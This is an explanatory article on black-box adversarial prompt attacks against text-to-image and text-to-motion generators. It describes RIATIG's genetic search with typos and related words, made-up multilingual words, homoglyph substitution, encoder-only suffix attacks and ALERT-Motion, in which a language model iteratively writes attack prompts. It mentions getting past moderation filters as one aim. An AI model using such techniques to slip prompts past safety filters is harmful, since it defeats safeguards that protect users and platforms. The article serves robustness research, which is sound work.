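# Black-box prompt attacks on text-to-image and text-to-motion models: language-model search and rule-based perturbation

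## What is a black-box prompt attack on a text-to-image or text-to-motion model?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt, and a text-to-motion model produces the movement of a three-dimensional human figure from one. Both learn from large collections of text paired with images or motions, and their output usually roughly matches the prompt. An adversarial prompt makes such a model produce something the text does not appear to describe. *RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which presents an attack on image generators, has a harmless demonstration in its accompanying code. The search starts from a sentence about grazing cows and tries to find a prompt that produces a picture of a large red and white boat on a lake. An attack is black-box if the person running the search can only send prompts and look at the outputs.

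### From text to image

Liu and colleagues describe an image generator as having three parts. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of the text. A second network maps the embedding to an encoding of an image, and a decoder turns that encoding into the image. Two embeddings that point in nearly the same direction have a cosine similarity close to 1, which is the usual sign that two texts have similar meanings.

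Stable Diffusion is the model that most attacks in this field use as their test case, according to the survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Its text encoder is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Its generator is a diffusion model. In training, an autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array $z$, the training procedure adds random noise to $z$ in steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy array, the step number $t$ and the embedding $c$ of the caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. At every step the network makes one prediction with the text and one without it, and combines them:

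$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The bracket is the difference that the text makes, and $\alpha$ amplifies it. The prompt enters only through $c$, so if an odd sentence has an embedding close to that of a sentence about a boat, the denoising will drift towards a boat, however a human reader interprets the sentence.

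### From text to motion

A motion is a sequence of body poses, one per frame. Most of the models discussed here were trained on HumanML3D, a dataset introduced in *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions from Text* (2022). Guo, Zou and colleagues took recordings from two existing motion-capture collections, converted them to 20 frames per second, trimmed any longer than ten seconds, and hired crowdworkers to describe each clip in at least five words. The dataset contains 14,616 motions, totaling 28.59 hours, and 44,970 descriptions. Each pose records how fast the body turns and travels, the height of its root point, the positions, velocities and rotations of the joints (the skeleton has 22), and whether the heels and toes touch the ground. This takes 263 numbers per frame (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *T2M-GPT*), so a ten-second clip holds a little over 50,000 numbers.

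Tevet, Raab and colleagues (2022) applied diffusion directly to these poses in *Human Motion Diffusion Model* (MDM). CLIP turns the prompt into a single vector, and a transformer processes the noisy frames together with that vector and the step number. At each step, MDM predicts the clean motion, whereas Stable Diffusion's network predicts the noise. MDM then adds a little less noise back and repeats, over 1,000 steps in the standard version. Predicting the motion itself lets the designers penalise physical faults during training, such as a foot that slides while it touches the ground. Tevet and colleagues chose diffusion because the relation between text and motion is many-to-many. "Kick" may mean a soccer kick or a karate kick, and either can be described in many ways. MDM therefore produces different motions for the same prompt on different runs.

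The other relevant diffusion model is MLD, introduced in *Executing your Commands via Motion Diffusion in Latent Space* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). MLD applies Stable Diffusion's design to motion. An autoencoder compresses a whole motion into a short code, diffusion runs on the code, and a decoder expands the result into poses in one pass. The paper reports that MLD runs about two orders of magnitude faster than diffusion on raw motion, which shortens the wait for an attacker who needs hundreds of outputs.

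T2M-GPT represents a motion clip as a string of at most 50 tokens, much as a language model represents text. An encoder compresses every four frames into one vector and replaces it with the nearest of 512 entries in a learned codebook. A transformer then predicts the tokens one at a time, from the CLIP embedding and the tokens so far, until it produces an end token. *MoMask* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses several layers of tokens. The base layer encodes the rough movement, and each further layer encodes the error left by the earlier ones. MoMask starts with every base token masked, predicts them all at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, masks the rest again and repeats. A second transformer then adds the remaining layers. The whole procedure takes at most 15 iterations, regardless of the motion's length.

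These designs date from 2022 and 2023, and newer systems still build on them. *SegMo* (2025) keeps the scheme of base and residual tokens, and *InteracTalker* (2025) is built on a motion diffusion model with a CLIP-encoded prompt. All four older models also rely on CLIP, and MDM and MLD keep it frozen during training. An encoder trained on captions of still images therefore has to represent sentences about movement.

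### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in an embedding would change the output. Because words are discrete, the attacker still can't use a gradient to go directly from one word to a better one. Liu and colleagues use gradients only to find which words in a prompt matter most. In the black-box setting, they estimate a word's importance by deleting it, querying the model again and measuring how much the output changes. A query is one prompt and the output the model returns.

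In a black-box attack on a classifier, the attacker can often edit the input until the classifier's confidence score changes. Liu and colleagues point out that image generators return no such score, and neither do motion generators. The attacker receives only an image or a clip and needs a separate method to score it, typically an encoder that turns the returned output and the desired one into embeddings and compares them. The attacker may know everything about this scoring method, since only the attacked model is a black box, but the search will be no better than the scoring method.

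### Three aims

Some attackers only want to spoil an output, and they succeed with any result that no longer shows what the user asked for. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues changed the content of Stable Diffusion's images by adding five random characters to an ordinary prompt.

Getting a chosen output is harder than getting any output that doesn't match the prompt. If the attacker wants a boat, a picture of a bus is a failure, even if it has nothing to do with the prompt.

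An attacker may instead try to get past a safety filter, which blocks certain prompts before generation or certain outputs after it. The attacker usually wants any picture of the forbidden kind, rather than one particular picture.

The aims can coincide, since an attacker may want a specific image that is also forbidden, and Liu and colleagues give the weakness of moderation filters as a motive for their work. But success at each aim needs separate evidence. Producing a boat doesn't test a filter, and a prompt that gets past a filter may not produce anything the attacker specified in advance. This distinction is easy to miss because papers use "targeted" in two senses. Zhang and colleagues use it for attacks that get past safeguards. Liu and colleagues, and Miao, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Autonomous LLM-Enhanced Adversarial Attack for Text-to-Motion*, use it for attacks that aim at a chosen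 output, which is the sense used in the formal problem.

### The targeted problem

With one notation for images and motions, the problem that both teams set themselves is

$$p^{\star} = \underset{p \in P}{\arg\max}\; s_{\text{out}}\big(G(p),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{\text{text}}(p,\, p_t) < \eta .$$

In the boat example, the target output $y_t$ is the picture of the red and white boat, and the target prompt $p_t$ is the plain sentence that describes it. $G$ is the model under attack, $p$ is a candidate prompt, $G(p)$ is the picture it produces, and $P$ is the set of all candidates the search considers. The function $s_{\text{out}}$ measures how similar two pictures are, and $s_{\text{text}}$ measures how similar two texts are. Both are cosine similarities between embeddings. The threshold $\eta$ is the maximum similarity allowed between the texts, which Miao and colleagues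 set at 0.4. The "arg max" selects $p^{\star}$, the candidate with the highest output similarity among those that stay within this limit.

A solution must have text far enough from the target prompt to satisfy the constraint, yet still produce something like the target picture. "A ship on the water" would produce something like the right picture, but its text is too close to the target prompt to satisfy the constraint. The sentence about cows satisfies the constraint easily but produces a picture of cows instead of the target.

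Liu and colleagues require the distance, defined as one minus cosine similarity, to exceed a threshold. This is equivalent to capping the similarity, since a similarity below 0.4 is a distance above 0.6. The values depend on the text encoder, so thresholds from different papers are not directly comparable.

The formula has no term for fluency, so gibberish would be a valid solution if it yielded the boat, and both teams have to add fluency by other means. It also treats $G$ as if each prompt had one output. A diffusion model starts from random noise and produces a new result every time, so a high score on a single query may be partly luck. The constraint stands in for detection. Miao and colleagues define a prompt as evading detection once its similarity to the target prompt falls below $\eta$, but a real filter has no access to the target prompt and could not compute this similarity.

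### Two weaknesses that are easy to confuse

A model can fail by giving different outputs for prompts that mean the same thing. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *SATO*, documented this for text-to-motion models by replacing words in the descriptions with synonyms. T2M-GPT's FID, a distance between generated and real motions (lower is better), rose from 0.141 on the original descriptions to 1.754 on the altered ones. Chen and colleagues link the failures to the text encoder, whose attention shifts from one word to another when a synonym is substituted. The altered embedding then leads to a wrong first token, and later tokens build on it. In many of their examples, correcting the first wrong token by hand restored the rest of the motion.

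A model can also fail by giving the same output for prompts that mean different things, and targeted attacks use this weakness. In the notation above, the synonym failure combines a high $s_{\text{text}}$ with a low $s_{\text{out}}$, while a targeted attack needs a low $s_{\text{text}}$ with a high $s_{\text{out}}$. Fixing one failure may not fix the other. A model might return the same waving motion for every paraphrase of "a person waves" and still return it for a sentence about the weather. Evidence that a model is unstable under synonyms is therefore a reason to worry about spoiled outputs, but we can infer fairly little from it about whether an attacker could steer the model to a chosen output.

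People can often legitimately describe the same motion in different words. Tevet and colleagues give the example of a kick, which one person might describe by how the leg moves and another by the anger it conveys. Two such descriptions could well score low on text similarity even though both are honest. The result is a weakness in the model only when a reader would not expect the motion from the text, and a cosine threshold is a rough test for that.

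### Two ways to search

Rule-based perturbation changes a prompt through edits that the attacker defines in advance, such as putting a space inside a word, swapping two letters, deleting a letter, replacing a letter with a numeral that looks like it, or replacing a word with a similar one. A search procedure (a genetic algorithm in RIATIG) tries many such edits and keeps those that bring the model's output closest to the target. The method is easy to inspect and repeat because every step is explicit, but the resulting prompts tend to contain misspellings and stray proper names. Miao and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar name may go unnoticed in an image prompt, where it could refer to a place or a person, but looks out of place in a motion prompt that describes somebody moving their arms.

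In LLM-driven search, a large language model writes the candidate prompts. The attacker describes the task in ordinary instructions, the LLM proposes a batch of prompts, the attacked model generates an output from each, and an encoder scores the outputs against the target. The LLM then receives the prompts and their scores as text and writes the next batch. ALERT-Motion, the attack of Miao and colleagues, works this way. Its LLM cannot process motion, so it receives only a score for each clip. Because the LLM composes whole sentences, its candidates are likely to be grammatical, and it can jump to wording that a series of small edits would take a long time to reach.

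### Why motion is harder than images

Miao and colleagues argue that attacks on image models do not carry over directly to motion models. Their reasons are plausible, but none of their experiments compares the difficulty of the two domains.

A motion depends on the order of its poses. Folding the arms and then releasing them involves much the same poses as releasing them and then folding them, but they are different motions. An adversarial prompt therefore has to get both the poses and their order right, and in a model that predicts tokens in sequence, an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

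Paired text and motion data is also scarce. HumanML3D has 44,970 descriptions, while Liu and colleagues put CLIP's training set at 400 million image-text pairs, nearly nine thousand times as many. Qian, Urbanek and colleagues extracted a motion dataset from web videos that is about 3.3 times the size of the largest one then available, but still thousands of times smaller than CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues trained T2M-GPT on fractions of HumanML3D and found that with a tenth of the data, the motions could still look good but no longer matched the text. The shortage therefore weakens the link between words and movement first. Targeted attacks exploit that link, so scarcity probably helps the attacker, and Miao and colleagues suggest larger training sets as a possible defence.

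Attacking a text-to-motion model is harder in one respect, because there is no settled way to measure how similar two motions are. For images, Liu and colleagues could use CLIP's image encoder. Miao and colleagues had to use a motion encoder from a system that matches motions to descriptions, which was trained on far less data. *ATM Enhanced Alignment for Text to Motion Generation* (2026) points out a further problem, which is that the usual training for aligning text and motion penalises all mismatched pairs alike. For a clip of someone who folds and then releases their arms, "fold arm" and "jump" count as equally wrong, although "fold arm" is much closer. An encoder trained this way may be poor at ranking near misses, and a search that advances by small improvements depends largely on that ranking.

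## How do rule-based attacks find a prompt, and why do they work?

The earliest rule-based attacks on image generators used words made up by hand. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" (Vögel, uccelli, oiseaux and pájaros) into "uccoisegeljaros". Most people can't read this word, but OpenAI's DALL·E 2 generated pictures of birds from it. Later attacks automated the search for odd prompts. All these attacks exploit differences between how people read a text and how a text encoder processes it.

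### Made-up words

Millière's trick depends on how the encoder splits text into tokens. CLIP, the encoder behind DALL·E 2, uses byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging letter sequences that often occur together. Common words become single tokens, while rare or invented words break into several shorter ones. An encoder with a vocabulary of whole words would instead treat "uccoisegeljaros" as unknown. The pieces of a bird word occurred in captions of bird pictures during training, so they became associated with birds. The same happens with pieces of Italian or German words, because web captions come in many languages even if the model isn't meant to be multilingual. A string made of several such pieces can therefore get an embedding close to that of "birds".

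That can't be the whole explanation, because the cuts don't have to follow the token boundaries. Millière also made "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" by cutting words without regard to those boundaries, and both produced birds. A second technique, evocative prompting, uses invented words whose letter combinations are typical of a category, even if they contain no meaningful piece of any real word. Invented words with the endings of Latin species names produced pictures of organisms, and "Woldenbüchel" produced what looks like a German or Austrian village.

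The results depend on the model. "Farpapmaripterling", built from four words for butterfly, gave butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E mini, an open model with a different tokenizer. "Maripofarterling" gave butterflies in both. One of the bird words gave houses in DALL·E mini, possibly because both the string and the houses looked French. Millière published sample images without success rates, so the work shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. The method has remained effective since the models of 2022. *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the mixing of languages and found that it still defeats several safeguards on image models.

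### Replacing single characters

The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look the same on a screen, but a computer stores them as three different characters. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) replaced one Latin letter in a prompt with a look-alike from another script, called a homoglyph. With a single Korean or Indian character in the prompt "A photo of an actress", DALL·E 2 produced faces and clothing stereotypically associated with the culture of that script. Struppek and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which they say learned the association from its training data.

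An attacker who wants a more specific effect has to find the right character among roughly 149,000 in Unicode. *Character As Pixels* (Kou, Pei and colleagues, 2023) proposed CharGrad for this search. The attacker chooses one word, such as "brown" in a prompt about brown dogs, and tries to remove that feature from the picture while keeping everything else. A picture scores higher if it still matches the rest of the prompt but no longer matches "brown".

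CharGrad first replaces every letter of the attacked word with a random character, which usually removes the feature but is easy to spot. It then restores the original letters one at a time, starting with the replacements that look least like the originals, and stops just before the attack would fail. For each remaining replacement, it samples five alternatives, queries the model with each, and estimates which direction of change helps the attack most. Comparing directions requires vectors, but a single character has no meaning to embed, so Kou and colleagues represent each replacement by the shift it causes in a language model's embeddings of the prompt and the attacked word. CharGrad picks the character whose shift best matches the helpful direction. Finally, it tries spreading the same amount of visual change over different letters, in case this scores higher.

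Kou and colleagues tested CharGrad on Stable Diffusion with 1,000 captions from each of two datasets. It replaced about 17% of the characters in the attacked word on one dataset and 12% on the other, compared with 25% and 23% for LeapAttack, the strongest competing method. It needed 84 to 243 queries per prompt, depending on the dataset and the number of refinement rounds, while a genetic algorithm needed 589 to 993. These figures are for removing a feature. Any picture without brown dogs scores well, so the attacker can't choose the new colour.

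### The weakness in the text encoder

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, showed that an attacker can find a damaging prompt without generating a single image. The attacker needs a copy of the CLIP text encoder $\tau$, which is public, and appends a string of five characters to the prompt $x$. The search looks for the string that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it was:

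$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\big(\tau(x),\, \tau(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the prompt with the added string. The attack is not black-box in the strict sense, because the attacker reads the encoder's embeddings, and one of the three search methods in the study also uses its gradients. The most effective of the three was a genetic algorithm with 50 generations of 20 candidates. That comes to about 1,000 runs of a text encoder, which is far cheaper than generating 1,000 images.

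Zhuang and colleagues measured how well Stable Diffusion's pictures matched the original prompts, using 20 prompts with ten images each. The average CLIP score, which measures the similarity between text and image, was 0.277 without an attack, 0.271 with five random characters, and 0.203 with the strings from the genetic algorithm. Ordinary noise therefore has little effect on the encoder, but a search can find particular strings that disrupt it. The search used only the encoder and the pictures still changed, so much of the weakness must lie in the encoder.

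It is often hard to tell why a particular string works. One suffix, which begins with an E, turned a black bicycle against a brick wall into something like the film robot WALL-E. The model might have combined "wall" with the "E", but this explains very little of the effect. When Zhuang and colleagues added "E", "WALLE" and "-E" to the prompt, the scores stayed between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the unaltered prompt's 0.293. The suffix had lowered the score to 0.217.

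Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that removes one chosen object. To remove "a young man", they had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man", deleted that ending from each, and recorded how every coordinate of the embedding changed. They then ran the search using only the coordinates that moved in the same direction all ten times. The average match between the pictures and the object to be removed fell from 0.229 to 0.186. As with CharGrad, the attacker can choose what disappears but not what appears instead.

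Newer encoders have the same problem. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) attacked SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with two text encoders. Unaltered prompts had a CLIP score of 31.90. One well-chosen character change lowered it to 28.33, and two lowered it to 24.65. With retrained encoders, the score fell less, to 29.37 and 27.14. The attack had to avoid creating new English words, because changing one letter can turn "bear" into "beer", and a picture of beer is then correct. Studies without this rule will count some correct pictures as successful attacks.

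Unoptimised changes to a prompt do much less. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), ordinary perturbations lowered the score of a newer model, FLUX-1.1-Pro, only from 32.05 to 32.00. This agrees with the random-character result, but it doesn't show how FLUX would do against a string chosen by a search.

### How RIATIG searches

Made-up words can produce a chosen picture, but someone has to invent them, and they are obviously strange. Liu and colleagues designed RIATIG to find a prompt automatically and make it look like an ordinary sentence with a few typing errors. As in the targeted problem described earlier, RIATIG tries to maximise the similarity between the generated and target pictures while keeping the text far enough from the target prompt.

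RIATIG uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate sentences and gives each a fitness score, which is the CLIP similarity between the picture the sentence produces and the target picture. It combines the better sentences (crossover), randomly changes the results (mutation), and repeats the cycle with the new population. It needs no gradient, so it suits a black-box attack.

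The search starts from one sentence that has nothing to do with the target. Liu and colleagues mutate it into a starting population of 300. Each mutation begins by choosing a word, with a preference for words that affect the score. In the black-box case, they measure this effect by deletion, as described earlier, and calculate for the $n$-th word

$$g_n = s_{\text{out}}\big(G(p), y_t\big) - s_{\text{out}}\big(G(p_{\setminus n}), y_t\big), \qquad I_n = \frac{e^{|g_n|}}{\sum_i e^{|g_i|}},$$

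where $p_{\setminus n}$ is the prompt without that word and $I_n$ is the probability of choosing it. A word counts as important whether its removal helps or hurts. This preference is weak, since the changes in cosine similarity are small numbers. If deleting one word changes the score by 0.1 and deleting another changes nothing, the first is only about a tenth more likely to be chosen. It is also expensive, at one extra query per word, and the code that Liu and colleagues released has a setting to turn it off.

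The algorithm then edits the chosen word in one of these ways:

- **Typing errors.** It inserts a space, swaps two letters or deletes one. Swaps and deletions leave the first and last letters alone, because people can usually still read such a word.
- **Look-alikes.** It replaces a letter with a similar-looking symbol, such as the number 1 for the letter l.
- **Related words.** It replaces the word with one taken from the neighbourhood of the target sentence. Word2vec, an older model that gives each word a vector, supplies the neighbours. The algorithm discards words that are too close to the target's own words, too far from them, or the wrong part of speech, and a language model ranks the remaining ones by how well they fit the sentence.

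After scoring the population, RIATIG keeps the best 25 sentences, draws pairs of parents from them and combines each pair into a child. It then mutates the child with probability $p_m$, which starts at 0.8 and changes from one generation to the next:

$$p_m \leftarrow \alpha\, p_m + \frac{\beta}{|s_c - s_{c-1}|}.$$

Here $s_c$ is the best score in generation $c$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. When the best score has barely changed, the denominator is small and mutation becomes more likely, which helps the search when it is stuck. If the score hasn't changed at all, the formula divides by zero, so a working program needs to cap the mutation probability. Fifty children make up the next generation.

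A child joins the set of solutions if its picture is similar enough to the target and its text is different enough from the target prompt. Liu and colleagues say the loop ends once it finds such a prompt, but their pseudocode continues to a fixed maximum number of generations and collects all the solutions. A final step cleans up the solutions by trying different prepositions, which have little effect on the picture, and keeping the most natural ones. It also replaces heavy misspellings with lighter ones where the model should treat both as unknown words.

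This last repair assumes an encoder with a dictionary of whole words, as in some older generators, where any misspelling removes the word from the prompt. CLIP instead splits "paking" and "parnikg" into different tokens, so the lighter misspelling might not produce the same picture.

### One generation, from cows towards a boat

Liu and colleagues' demonstration starts from "a herd of cows that are grazing on the grass". The target sentence is "a large red and white boat floating on top of a lake". Only these two sentences come from the demonstration. The intermediate prompts and all the scores below are made up to illustrate the steps, and the example uses four candidates instead of 300.

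| Candidate | Edit | Similarity to the boat picture |
|---|---|---|
| a herd of cows that are grazing on the gra ss | space inserted | 0.42 |
| a herd of cwos that are grazing on the grass | letters swapped | 0.44 |
| a herd of cows that are drifting on the grass | verb related to "floating" | 0.50 |
| a herd of cows that are grazing on the marina | noun related to "boat" | 0.55 |

Suppose the algorithm keeps the best two sentences, which score 0.55 and 0.50. It chooses parents with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. Because $e^{0.55}$ and $e^{0.50}$ are close, the two sentences would have a 51% and a 49% chance of being chosen. Most of the selection therefore happens when the algorithm discards the weaker candidates, and the choice among the survivors is close to random.

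Crossover might take "drifting" from one parent and "marina" from the other, giving "a herd of cows that are drifting on the marina". Mutation might then misspell "cows" as "cwos". The algorithm queries the model with this prompt and compares the picture with the target. If the score is 0.68, the child is better than either parent. The algorithm checks the child against both thresholds and adds it to the next generation whether or not it passes.

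The misspelling weakens the reference to cows, which the attacker doesn't want in the picture, and the borrowed words bring in water and boats. One of the published examples follows the same pattern, turning "a clock that is on the side of a tower" into a sentence about "cassavas" on the side of a "towe r". But every borrowed word related to boats also brings the text closer to the target prompt, and the second threshold limits how close it can get.

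A sentence as strange as this can work because CLIP seems to make limited use of sentence structure. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct captions from CLIP embeddings, they recovered about a third of the words with a standard encoder and very little of the word order. They suggest that CLIP treats a sentence somewhat like an unordered bag of words. If so, "marina" adds boats to the embedding even in a sentence about cows grazing on it.

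### Results on six image generators

Liu and colleagues attacked AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN with full access to the models' internals. These three are generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator that diffusion models have largely replaced. The other three attacks were black-box and used substitutes for large commercial models. They attacked DALL·E mini in place of the original DALL·E, and an open reimplementation in place of Google's Imagen. For DALL·E 2, they ran the search on an open copy and then tested the prompts on OpenAI's service. The DALL·E 2 result shows that prompts can transfer from a copy to the original, since the search received no feedback from OpenAI's model.

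Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful at R-1 if an independent model ranked the target caption first among 100 captions for how well it fitted the generated picture. For R-3, the target caption had to rank in the top three. In the white-box tests, RIATIG succeeded at R-1 on 8 of 10 targets for AttnGAN, 8 for DM-GAN and 9 for DF-GAN. At R-3 the numbers were 9, 10 and 10. The competing attacks failed on these models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' small, single-language training data. Mixed-language words are unlikely to work on a model that was not trained on those languages.

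The black-box tests compared RIATIG with five other attacks. Two were Millière's techniques. A third, "hidden vocabulary," reuses gibberish that appears in DALL·E 2's pictures. The other two, homoglyph replacement and TextFooler (an attack on text classifiers), were designed to spoil outputs, and Liu and colleagues adapted them to aim for a specific output.

| Attack | DALL·E mini (R-1) | DALL·E 2 (R-1) | Imagen (R-1) | Text similarity to target | Perplexity |
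|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIATIG | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.23–0.27 | 420–872 |
| Mixed-language words | 8/10 | 9/10 | 6/10 | 0.39–0.46 | 4,931–6,815 |
| Evocative words | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0.14–0.17 | 5,608–6,139 |
| Hidden vocabulary | 3/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 0.16–0.18 | 5,074–5,285 |
| Homoglyphs | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0.06–0.09 | 982–1,116 |
| TextFooler | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0.16–0.18 | 1,848–2,625 |

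In the last two columns, lower values mean stealthier prompts. The paper labels the first of these columns "semantic distance", but the values are cosine similarities. With ten targets per model, the gap between RIATIG and Millière's mixed-language words on the two DALL·E models is a single success and could be chance. The gap is much larger in perplexity, which measures how unnatural a text is by how poorly a language model predicts it. RIATIG therefore improved on Millière's words mainly in readability, with a clear gain in success only on the Imagen substitute.

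The similarity and perplexity given for DM-GAN, 0.27 and 420.16, are probably wrong. They are identical to those for DALL·E mini, and the same perplexity appears again in a second test on DALL·E mini.

The follow-up experiments give better evidence of why the method works. With 50 new pairs of starting sentence and target, RIATIG succeeded at R-1 in 45 cases on DALL·E mini and 42 on DF-GAN, so its high success rate on the first ten pairs wasn't an accident. Liu and colleagues also replaced their mutation rules with random insertions, swaps and deletions. Successes at R-1 fell from 9 in 10 to zero on DALL·E mini and from 9 to 1 on DF-GAN, but only from 8 to 7 on DM-GAN. The source of related words also made a large difference. On DALL·E mini, RIATIG had 9 successes with Word2vec, 7 with GloVe, a similar model, and 4 with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. Random typing errors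 were nearly enough by themselves on DM-GAN, but they rarely produced the target picture on DALL·E mini and DF-GAN, where most of the effect seems to come from words related to the target.

RIATIG did far worse in later tests. *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025), which introduces a competing attack, reports R-1 success rates of 5% to 9% for RIATIG on DALL·E, DALL·E 2 and Imagen. Evocative words and hidden vocabulary also did much worse than in the original comparison, at 2% and 3%, which suggests that the test was harder. Another reason may be that RIATIG used only 375 to 472 queries per prompt. If the starting population was still 300, that left enough for one to three full generations of 50, and a genetic algorithm can't do much in so few. The original success rates are best read as results for models from 2018 to 2022 with a generous number of queries.

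### What fixed edits leave behind, and what they offer

Published RIATIG prompts include "a tr ee standing next to Baruntse" and one about kiteboarding "next to Dane Dacus". The rules make such names likely. A replacement has to be related to the target, but the algorithm discards the closest words because they would reveal the target. If the target is a mountain, "hill" and "peak" may be too close, while Baruntse, a mountain in Nepal, is still allowed. A name also passes the part-of-speech check as a noun and reads fluently after "next to". No step checks whether the whole sentence makes sense. The misspellings occur because the rules allow them and the fitness score doesn't penalize them.

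When Miao and colleagues adapted RIATIG to motion models, the prompts contained wrong words, extra spaces and names such as "Boris Novachkov". Stray names are more conspicuous in motion prompts, and RIATIG's success rate was also lower on these models. Zhang and colleagues distinguish edits to characters, words and whole sentences. RIATIG edits characters and words, and rewriting the whole sentence would be the natural way to remove the stray names and errors.

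Fixed rules still have practical advantages. An edit takes almost no computation, only a random choice or a lookup in a table of word vectors, so nearly all the computation goes into the queries. With a local model and fixed random seeds, another researcher can repeat a search exactly and see which edit raised the score. An attack that relies on a commercial LLM is harder to repeat, since the provider may change the model or the model may refuse the task. Miao and colleagues found that the LLM's replies sometimes failed to meet the requirements when the instructions were long, though they don't mention refusals.

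Later work also uses genetic search without character edits. *PromptEvolver* (2026) evolves natural-language prompts for prompt inversion, the task of recovering a prompt from an image.

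## How does a language model search for a prompt?

In ALERT-Motion, which Miao and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, ordinary code runs the search loop and an LLM makes every wording change. The LLM follows three instructions: expansion, refinement and update.

### The three instructions

The search starts from a single motion description, $p_0$, which ChatGPT makes up at random. The LLM then follows the expansion instruction once, writing variants that differ from $p_0$ in only a few words. Miao and colleagues included this step because a search from one sentence could get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no small change improves even though much better prompts exist.

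The LLM's refinement instruction is to reword a prompt and return only a motion description. Miao and colleagues added this step because the LLM sometimes fails to follow long instructions, and they say it keeps the prompts fluent and related to movement. But when they left it out, perplexity fell from 113 to 62 (lower counts as more natural text), and the motions matched their targets less well. The step therefore seems to help mainly with relevance.

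The program sends each refined prompt to the motion model and scores the resulting clip. It then gives the LLM all the refined prompts with their scores, along with the update instruction, which is to write better prompts by combining parts of these while keeping the meaning of the originals. The new prompts go through refinement again, and the two steps alternate until the program reaches its iteration limit.

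Miao and colleagues write each step as a transition from one set of prompts to the next:

$$S_{k+1} \leftarrow T(S_k, a_k) = \mathrm{LLM}(I, S_k).$$

Here $S_k$ is the current set, $a_k$ is the action taken, and $I$ is the text of the instruction for that action. With $I_E$, $I_R$ and $I_U$ for the three instructions, the steps are

$$S_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(I_E, \{p_0\}), \qquad S_{2k} \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(I_R, S_{2k-1}), \qquad S_{2k+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}\big(I_U, \mathrm{cat}(S_{2k}, S'_{2k})\big).$$

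$S'_{2k}$ is the list of scores, and "cat" joins the prompts and scores into one piece of text. Only the even-numbered sets, which hold refined prompts, receive scores. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring prompt from all these sets, provided its text is far enough from the target prompt.

In these formulas, the LLM receives only the latest set at each update. A strong prompt from an early round can still be selected at the end, but if the LLM drops its wording, later rounds can't build on it. The formulas also contain no description of the target. Unless the full update instruction includes one, the LLM can learn about the target only from the scores.

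In the formula, the LLM works from a list of prompts with one score each, which RIATIG also uses. Miao and colleagues argue that their LLM has richer information than attacks such as RIATIG that follow a single number, but the two methods differ only in how they use the list. RIATIG's code can only sort it, whereas an LLM might detect that prompts with "rest" score better than prompts with "stay" and write more prompts with "rest".

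### How the program scores a motion

The score is the cosine similarity between the generated motion and the target motion $y_t$, after an encoder $E_m$ has turned both into embeddings:

$$s_{\text{out}}\big(G(p), y_t\big) = \frac{E_m(G(p)) \cdot E_m(y_t)}{\lVert E_m(G(p))\rVert \, \lVert E_m(y_t)\rVert}.$$

The encoder comes from TMR, a system that searches a collection of motions for the one that best fits a written description. Petrovich, Black and Varol (2023), in *TMR*, trained one encoder for descriptions and another for motions, with the aim of giving a description and its motion similar embeddings. They trained on batches of $N = 32$ matching pairs. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between description $i$ and motion $j$, one part of the training minimises

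$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left( \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}/\tau}} \right), \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The first fraction approaches 1 when a description is much closer to its own motion than to the other motions in the batch. The second approaches 1 when a motion is much closer to its own description than to the other descriptions. Some mismatched pairs are not wrong, because one clip may have the description "person walks" and another "human walks". Petrovich and colleagues therefore ignored mismatched pairs if a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a decoder to rebuild each motion from its embedding, which probably makes the embedding retain more of the movement. On a smaller dataset, the decoder raised the share of searches with the right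 motion in the top three results from 37% to 42%.

TMR seems to give partial credit to motions that nearly match the description. When Petrovich and colleagues searched for a handstand, the right clip came first, followed mainly by cartwheels with lower scores. A search for somebody swimming returned three clips that showed or resembled swimming, then two wrong ones in which the body was also horizontal.

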